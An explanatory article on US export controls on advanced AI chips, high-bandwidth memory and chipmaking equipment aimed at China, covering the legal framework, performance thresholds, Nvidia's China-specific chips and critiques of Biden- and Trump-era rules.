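# US export controls on chips and AI under Biden and Trump, and the case for tighter rules

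## How does a US export control on a chip work?

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item to a given country or company, or for a given use. The United States has long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products with military uses. Since 2018 it has also used them to limit China's access to advanced computer chips, to the machines that make those chips and, most recently, to the computing power that companies rent from data centres. Donald Trump's first administration (2017 to 2021) mostly targeted individual Chinese companies. Joe Biden's (2021 to 2025) restricted whole classes of chips and machines for all of China, and Trump's second has loosened some limits and tightened others. The stated reason, which has changed less than the rules, is that these chips train and run artificial intelligence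 (AI) and the Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put commercial technology to military use.

People have long argued over whether the controls are tight enough. Much of that argument depends on legal details, because two rules that sound alike can have very different effects on what a Chinese company can buy.

### The law and the agency

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. It gave the president a permanent power to control dual-use exports without relying on emergency powers, as the rules had for most of the previous two decades. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the act as putting long-standing practice into statute without requiring changes to the rules for any particular country.

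The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on them. ECRA covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. A chip therefore stays under US rules after its first sale, and a reseller in Singapore may need a US licence to resell it.

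BIS can act quickly because ECRA exempts export controls from the usual requirement that federal agencies publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect. According to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, BIS issued three chip rules in 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, enforceable before the comment period closed, partly so that buyers could not stockpile in the meantime. The same freedom lets a new administration reverse its predecessor's rules without going to Congress. It can even stop enforcing a rule and leave the text in place. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the rule stayed in the printed regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*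 (2026).

### Needing a licence and getting one

The licence requirement determines whether a sale needs a licence, and the licensing policy determines whether BIS is likely to grant it. The section of the regulations that covers advanced chips, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR (the government's online edition), sets these out in separate paragraphs.

Three licensing policies are common. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show why it should not. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to withhold it. The same item can fall under different policies depending on the buyer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, needs a licence for any buyer in China.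 The presumption is denial if the buyer is a Chinese company, but approval if it is the Chinese branch of, say, a South Korean company.

A government can thus loosen or tighten a control substantially without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. Every sale still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default.

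Technology on the US government's control list can often be exported without a licence. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China*, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares briefings for members of Congress, about $22.6 billion of US exports to China in 2020 involved listed technology. BIS required licences for $478 million of that, or 2.1%. These figures predate the broad chip controls of 2022, so they are a poor guide to AI chip exports today.

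### Controls on an item

BIS has four main ways to require a licence for a sale. The most direct is to give a technical description of the product in its Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, dates from October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first restricted exports of these chips, and computers containing them, to China.

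An item control has the advantage that nobody has to work out what the buyer intends. When it covers every buyer in a country, it is a countrywide control, and a hospital there needs the same licence as an army laboratory. But a manufacturer can design a new chip that falls just short of the description, as Nvidia and its rival AMD have both done for the Chinese market. The control's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how the entry measures a chip.

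The main measure is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the values it multiplies. The rule text in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

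MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the step that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Chip companies count each step as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. One can usually multiply the speed on a datasheet by the bit length.

The formula multiplies by bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

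Two Nvidia chips serve as reference points in most of the debate. The A100, released in 2020, has an advertised peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992, or about 4,990

Its successor, the H100, reaches about 989 trillion:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

The H100 thus has a little over three times the TPP of the A100, which is only 4% above the 4,800 threshold that BIS has used since 2022. Nvidia also advertises an H100 speed roughly twice the one used to calculate TPP. TPP excludes this higher figure, which assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation (known as sparsity).

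The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with modern three-dimensional transistors. BIS added it in 2023 because buyers can link small chips together. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is far below the 4,800 threshold, but three of them together reach it. If that chip has an area of 270 square millimetres, its performance density is 1,600 ÷ 270, or about 5.93. Entry 3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 if their performance density is at least 3.2. At 5.92 or above, they fall in the same top category as chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the example chip does too. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as many gaming processors.

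Both measures cover only arithmetic. An AI chip also has to fetch data from memory, and it often has to wait for that data. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the early rules focused on raw computing power and underestimated memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. BIS has since added a separate line for HBM to entry 3A090, and its January 2026 policy for the H200 class caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

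### Which countries, and whose companies

A control on an item applies to specified destinations. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, with allies and close partners mostly in group A and countries of concern in group D. The most important group for chip controls is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not formally in D:5, so the chip rules often refer to "D:5 or Macau". Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile concerns.

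The list of countries that require a licence has changed several times. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers.

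A licence requirement based only on destination would be easy to avoid, since a Chinese company could take delivery at a subsidiary abroad. Since November 2023 the requirement has therefore also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) restated that it applies to any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is. A sale to an Irish subsidiary of a Beijing company needs the same licence as a sale to the head office. The rule works only if the seller knows who owns the customer, which can be hard to establish.

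### Controls on a use or a named organisation

An end-use control restricts an item based on what the buyer will do with it. The October 2022 rule included both an item control on chips and an end-use control, which required a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. An end-use control can cover components too ordinary to list on their own without restricting harmless trade in them.

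End-use controls cannot easily catch a buyer who lies, because they generally bind only a seller who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS publishes red flags, warning signs that oblige a seller to look harder, but CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (September 2025) points out that the knowledge standard limits companies' liability for where their goods end up. A restriction that relies more on end use therefore depends more on the diligence of companies that want to make the sale.

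BIS can instead restrict sales to particular buyers by putting them on the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that it considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to sell a listed organisation goods that its unlisted competitors may be able to buy without one. The best-known case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which the first Trump administration added to the list.

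Naming buyers spares companies that BIS does not want to restrict, but it reaches only those on the list. CRS notes that listings have covered particular parts of a firm and named subsidiaries, so unlisted affiliates may be able to keep buying. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

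### Controls on goods made abroad

Most AI chips are made in Asia, so it isn't obvious that US export controls apply to them. The foreign direct product rule extends those controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign item can come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. A Taiwanese factory with an American etching machine on its production line can meet the second test even if the chip contains no American parts.

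Many transactions in items under US jurisdiction do not need a licence. BIS tells companies to determine separately whether the item, destination, end use and end user call for one. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule against a single customer, Huawei, extending US controls to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the company. In October 2022 it applied the same method to advanced AI chips for all of China.

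Under a related test, called *de minimis*, a foreign product comes under US rules if its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, ordinarily 25% for goods going to China. A product below that share is exempt unless another rule covers it. BIS can lower the share to zero, as it did for some advanced lithography machines in October 2023, so that any controlled US content is enough.

### Why the rules have force outside the United States

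The US can enforce its rules on a sale between Taiwan and China because the companies involved currently mostly depend on American suppliers. They depend on them because making an AI chip takes several steps, and a few firms control each one.

The supply chain starts with a designer, which usually does not manufacture its own chips. The leading designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American. They depend on design software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American, and Siemens EDA, which is German and American. The designer sends its files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the overwhelming majority of the most advanced AI chips. BIS also regulates this step, through a rule that requires foundries to check whose designs they are making.

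HBM comes from a separate set of factories, and South Korean companies make most of it. CSIS puts SK Hynix's share of the 2023 market at 53%, Samsung's at 38%, and the American company Micron's at 9%.

Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from a small group of suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, make much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting a chip's layers. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, December 2022) estimated that Dutch, Japanese and American companies supplied 90% of the equipment needed for advanced chips.

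The foreign direct product rule lets the US control chips made abroad with American equipment. Rasser and Wolf reasoned that since every chip factory uses at least some of that equipment, every advanced AI processor in the world had come under US control. No other government restricted those processors at the time, so a rule that applied only on American soil would have left nearly all of them unrestricted.

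The United States has a strong position but shares it with other countries. It has no equivalent of the Dutch company ASML and only a small part of the HBM market. Rasser and Wolf saw Dutch and Japanese cooperation as essential because they thought Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes for some of the restricted American machines within months. They also took seriously the risk that foreign companies would start designing American content out of their products, since the rule would not cover a factory with no American tools or software. It seems that the rule works best while American equipment is hard to replace, and that each use of it gives foreign companies a reason to look for replacements.

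The chain ends at the data centre, where thousands of chips work together. Large American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the dominant operators outside China, but many other firms, in many countries, also buy chips and rent out computing time. A customer who rents never takes possession of a chip, and only data crosses a border. Rasser and Wolf observed that in 2022 neither US nor allied controls prevented a Chinese company from renting advanced computing abroad, unless the provider knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction.

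## What did Trump's first term restrict, and what did Biden add on AI chips?

The first Trump administration's company-by-company approach began with ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, so it stopped most of its operations within weeks. Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. The ban showed how badly losing American chips could hurt a Chinese company, though it didn't limit what other Chinese companies could buy.

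Huawei was a harder target, because many suppliers kept selling to it after BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China, a business magazine, that companies treated their goods as outside the rules if they had not shipped them from the United States. Many of those goods were exempt because they contained too little American content to be covered under the *de minimis* test. BIS therefore applied the foreign direct product rule in May 2020, at first to chips Huawei had designed. In August it extended the rule to almost any chip made with American tools or software if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC, which had been making Huawei's best phone processors, stopped supplying Huawei in September.

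The administration also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch let ASML's licence to deliver one to a Chinese customer expire. In December 2020 BIS added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the Entity List.

Huawei and SMIC could still buy a lot. A temporary general licence let suppliers support Huawei's existing networks and phones until August 2020, and BIS later allowed Qualcomm to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones and Intel to sell it laptop processors. BIS reviewed applications to supply SMIC case by case, except that it presumed denial for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The nanometre figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more advanced technology.

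A company's presence on the Entity List is evidently a poor guide to how much it can buy. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. These are maximum values, and companies often ship less than a licence allows. The period covers parts of both administrations, so neither was solely responsible.

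### From companies to a technology

The Huawei rule gave Biden's officials a method they could use more widely. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress set up to study AI and defence. He told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown that the US had the regulatory tools to cut China off. The commission recommended export controls on China in 2021, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar case. By then several people from both groups had joined the White House staff.

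Biden approved the plan by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands about joining the controls were moving slowly. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. In August they privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly explained the reasoning on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the US had previously followed a "sliding scale" policy of needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted it to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also pointed to that year's US and allied restrictions on Russia, and argued that export controls could degrade an adversary's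 battlefield capabilities over time as well as keep it from acquiring new ones.

Under a sliding scale, the government allows the sale of older chips as newer ones appear. Sullivan's aim instead implied a fixed ceiling on the performance of chips that Chinese buyers could get. *Back to the Future*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, calls this a "freeze-in-place" strategy. Under a fixed ceiling, the gap between the chips Chinese buyers and American companies can buy grows with each new generation.

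Sullivan also spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should restrict few technologies, but strictly. According to The Wire China, Biden told his staff to be "surgical" with the chip controls but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. These aims are hard to combine, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will keep finding reasons to restrict more technologies.

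BIS published the rule on 7 October 2022. It had listed 28 Chinese organisations between 2015 and 2021 for reasons such as work on supercomputers with military uses. It now argued that military-civil fusion made it harder for sellers to tell which products would end up in military programmes, a problem that a countrywide control avoids. BIS said it wanted to hinder uses such as military planning, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. It reviewed most applications to sell these chips to China under a presumption of denial.

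### The 2022 threshold and the chips designed to miss it

The original version of entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- The chip scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP.
- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and all of its connections.

The second condition reflected how companies train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow connection leaves processors idle. According to CSIS, the rule assumed that AI capability depended on raw processing power and the ability to network large numbers of chips. BIS limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other processors but did not limit its memory bandwidth, because the rule excluded data moving to or from "volatile memories", a category that includes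 HBM.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions. The A100 only just met them, with a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, so the company had a strong reason to look for an alternative. It made the A800 by keeping the A100's arithmetic speed and slowing the connection to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia did the same to the H100, which has a connection of 900 gigabytes per second, to make the H800. CSIS puts the H800's connection at 300 gigabytes per second and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, puts it at 450, but both figures are well below the limit.

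Tom's Hardware notes that the slower connection made the chips less efficient in supercomputers running communication-heavy work. But it also reports that by late 2023 Chinese organisations were training AI on the H800 without significant problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. BIS seems to have overestimated how much a slower connection would hold back a capable engineering team. CSIS makes a similar criticism and adds that manufacturers could understate connection speeds or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later.

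Chinese companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s by August 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia plans three AI chips for China after US restrictions*.

### What BIS changed in 2023

In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed condition from entry 3A090, although it told a commenter in the same document that it was keeping the condition. It also added performance density and split the entry into two paragraphs. The entry now covered any chip that fit any row of this table.

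| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

BIS kept 4,800 as the TPP at which a chip is covered regardless of its density. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered only if it is dense enough. Summaries often leave out this density condition. CSIS, for example, writes that BIS reduced the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

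The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, and the H800 the same as the H100, so both came under the first row once connection speed stopped counting. Officials said the density threshold would capture the two chips, Export Compliance Daily reported at the time, but it wasn't needed for that. The density test targeted smaller chips that buyers could combine. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. A half-size version would have half the TPP but the same density, so the second row would cover it.

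Sellers needed a licence to export data-centre chips in 3A090.a to China, which BIS denied by default. For those in 3A090.b, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment to a Chinese buyer. If neither BIS nor the other agencies objected within 25 days, the seller could ship without a licence, unless the buyer was military. The exception was also open to powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of 5,280 according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

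BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain chips through them.

### How the H20 fitted under the new limits

Within weeks Nvidia had samples of a new chip for China. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, published its specifications on 9 November, before the 2023 rule had taken effect. The H20 can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give the same TPP:

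148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

That is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the third row of the table begins. Because the TPP is above 1,600, the density matters too. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* lists it as 2.9, below the 3.2 in the fourth row, so the H20 fell outside the entry. If its TPP had been 2,400, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and wait 25 days before the first sale, which would have given the government a chance to object.

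The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor choice for the most compute-heavy kinds of training. But it "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", chiefly memory bandwidth, as Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and reads from it at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.6 for the H100, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Because BIS had dropped the connection-speed condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

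| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Within the 2022 entry? | Within the 2023 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 300 to 450 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. The chip does little arithmetic on each piece of data, so one with fast memory can finish sooner than one with faster processors. Patel and colleagues calculated that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar figure, but only for particular workloads, and reports a 25%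 shorter wait per token when the chip handles few requests at once. When a chip handles many requests at once, it does more arithmetic for each read from memory, so the H100's faster processors help more.

TPP can be misleading on its own. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a TPP of over 5,000, more than twice the H20's, but TechPowerUp cites an assessment by SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, that the H20 performs better in practice because of its memory.

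### Could BIS have closed the gaps sooner?

Critics object first that BIS acted too slowly. Nvidia introduced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, and BIS took eleven more months to restrict it. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. BIS had brought the 2022 rule into force almost at once to prevent stockpiling, but Chinese buyers then had about a year in which they could stockpile the A800.

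Officials reply that many parties had a say. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, some complaining that it did not define an "operation", and worked with its industry advisory committees on a new formula. The agencies also had to agree with one another, which took months. Four former officials told The Wire China that the agencies had argued over where to set the 2023 limit. According to one person, the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and the White House refused. So part of the delay came from a dispute over whether to close the gap.

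The need to win allies' support is a weaker excuse with AI chips. The US needed Japan and the Netherlands for the controls on chipmaking equipment, but it could already restrict Nvidia's and AMD's chips through the foreign direct product rule. BIS had also shown it could act before its allies did. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said in October 2022 that the US had been willing to go alone as a "down payment" while it negotiated.

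A second objection is that companies can design chips around a published threshold. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, answered this by warning Nvidia, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that if it redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". That would have worked if BIS had been able to move that fast. Thea Kendler, who oversaw the writing of the rules at BIS, was more modest. She told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that officials did the best they could with information that kept changing.

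A fixed limit is not necessarily a mistake, since Sullivan's policy relied on one to widen the US lead. But the 2022 and 2023 limits covered only some of the qualities that make a chip useful, and Nvidia could improve the others. BIS knew its measures were crude. In the 2023 rule, it asked for ideas on hardware that would let up to 256 AI chips work together at full speed but restrict their communication with anything outside the group. Such hardware could have trained small and medium-sized models but would have been of little use for the largest.

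Memory bandwidth is the hardest omission to judge. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that it was changing the thresholds to control chips for AI *training*, and by that standard it was reasonable to leave out a chip that is slow at training and fast at inference. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out this argument without fully endorsing it: the controls had a narrow aim, and banning inference chips would shift them towards limiting how China uses AI, which might provoke Beijing. A narrow rule is also easier to defend to companies and allies. BIS told commenters that it had chosen focused controls to avoid impairing civilian trade. But the same document listed China's "deployment" of AI models as a concern, so inference was partly within the rule's purpose.

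The distinction between training and inference has since become much less clear. IFP points out that developers now use inference to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Models that reason at length before answering also need far more inference than earlier ones did. IFP wrote in April 2025 that technical people in the industry could see the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year earlier. This makes the omission easier to excuse in October 2023 than in late 2024.

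The rules also became inconsistent in December 2024, when BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, but only as a separate component. A Chinese company could still buy an H20 chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached. IFP proposed either limiting memory bandwidth or controlling data-centre chips that come with restricted memory.

BIS arguably could have stopped many H20 sales without writing a new threshold, because its October 2022 end-use control on Chinese supercomputers also covered less powerful chips like the H20. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or half as many 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit figure, assuming they used a reduced-precision format that Nvidia calls TF32. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, it would take about 4,500.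 In either case, a buyer of several hundred thousand chips would have had to spread them over dozens of small clusters to stay below the limit, which would be unusual for a data centre.

The Biden administration did not use that power against the H20 in general, and the chip remained available in China until Trump's second administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned it. They had fourteen months to do so after Patel and colleagues published its specifications. Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024 alone, by IFP's count.

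## Did both administrations leave China too free to buy chipmaking equipment and memory?

Limits on Nvidia's chips do much less if Chinese factories can make equivalent ones. An AI processor combines an advanced logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. Chinese companies depend on foreign machines to make both, and until the end of 2024 they could also buy HBM from South Korea. Trump's first administration kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China and put SMIC on the Entity List, but SMIC could still get licences for a lot of other equipment. Biden's officials tightened the equipment rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Over roughly the same period, China's yearly purchases of foreign equipment rose by two-thirds.

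### How SMIC reached 7 nanometres

Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC had to use the older deep ultraviolet kind, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image. A standard formula gives the narrowest closely packed lines that a machine can print in a single exposure:

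line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and it is 1.35 for an immersion machine. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and chipmakers can get it down to about 0.28:

0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

The finest lines on a "7-nanometre" chip are about half as wide as those SMIC's machines could print in a single pass. SMIC therefore used multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. CSIS notes that TSMC had made its early 7-nanometre chips the same way, so the method was already known.

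Multiple patterning is expensive. Each wafer makes more passes through the machines, and every pass has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so more chips come out faulty. Common versions of the method also use extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines, which is one reason the controls cover deposition and etching machines as well as lithography machines.

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. The phone had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit that BIS had set the year before. CSIS treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that BIS had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. But the analysis firm TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before Biden's first rule. The phone is therefore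 better evidence that the rule failed to stop SMIC from making such chips in quantity than that SMIC learned to make them despite the rule.

### The equipment rules of 2022 and 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS required a licence to send a short list of advanced chipmaking machines to anyone in China. It also required one for a much wider range of goods if the seller knew they would go to a plant making advanced chips. The rule barred "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and residents, from supporting such plants without a licence, which forced American engineers to stop servicing machines there.

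BIS counted a plant as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers also build HBM, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 18 nanometres or less

In October 2023 BIS added to the list of machines that need a licence for export to anywhere in China. Japan had begun requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, in late 2023.

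These measures left out a slightly older ASML machine, the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. The US required a licence for it only for sales to a select set of advanced plants. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the report of a bipartisan investigation into five toolmakers. According to the report, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The buyers generally said they wanted the 1980i for older kinds of chips. That may often have been true, since the machine is also useful for 28-nanometre production, but neither ASML nor the US could easily check where a machine would end up.

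As CSIS explains, the rules also let American toolmakers supply advanced Chinese plants from factories abroad, even plants on the Entity List, as long as no US person helped make, sell, install or service the machines.

### What the December 2024 rule did

BIS tried to close several of these gaps on 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on HBM, 24 types of equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Raimondo called the package the culmination of the administration's "targeted approach".

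The HBM control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density: the rate at which a stack delivers data, in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack needs a licence for China if it scores above 2. For example, an HBM2 stack, a type that dates from the late 2010s, might deliver 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimetres:

256 ÷ 92 ≈ 2.8

BIS's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), states that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS set the limit per unit of area so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. An exception still lets sellers supply HBM2 to some Chinese customers after checking how they will use it. In practice, the ban therefore begins with the next version, HBM2E, which Huawei's main AI processors depended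 on.

*Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) is a ChinaTalk discussion of the package, recorded the day the package came out. In it, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an AI chip and that China took about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales. Those sales were unrestricted for the first two years of the chip controls.

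BIS had previously used the foreign direct product rule to control chips made with American machines. It then extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains such chips. For example, a Taiwanese factory might use an American etching tool to make a simple controller chip, which a South Korean company then puts in a deposition machine. Selling that machine to China can now require a US licence, even though no part of it is American. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that practically every chip plant uses at least one qualifying American tool, so it told sellers to treat the presence of any chip as a red flag.

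BIS applied this test in two rules. One covers a fairly short list of advanced machines bound for any buyer in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but only if one of a few named organisations is involved. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts sixteen of these organisations, nine newly listed and seven already on the list.

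BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, reasoning that their governments belonged to the multilateral export control groups and had the authority to impose their own restrictions on the machines. The exemption does not cover a company's factories elsewhere, so Tokyo Electron can ship from Japan under Japanese rules but needs a US licence to ship the same machine from Malaysia. The rule stopped American toolmakers from avoiding US controls by shipping from factories abroad, but it did not affect most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell from their home countries.

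### What critics found missing within a day

Gregory Allen of CSIS, who also took part in the discussion, thought the package was stronger than the October 2023 update but had major gaps. Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, called the October 2022 controls excellent and gave the new package no better than a C+.

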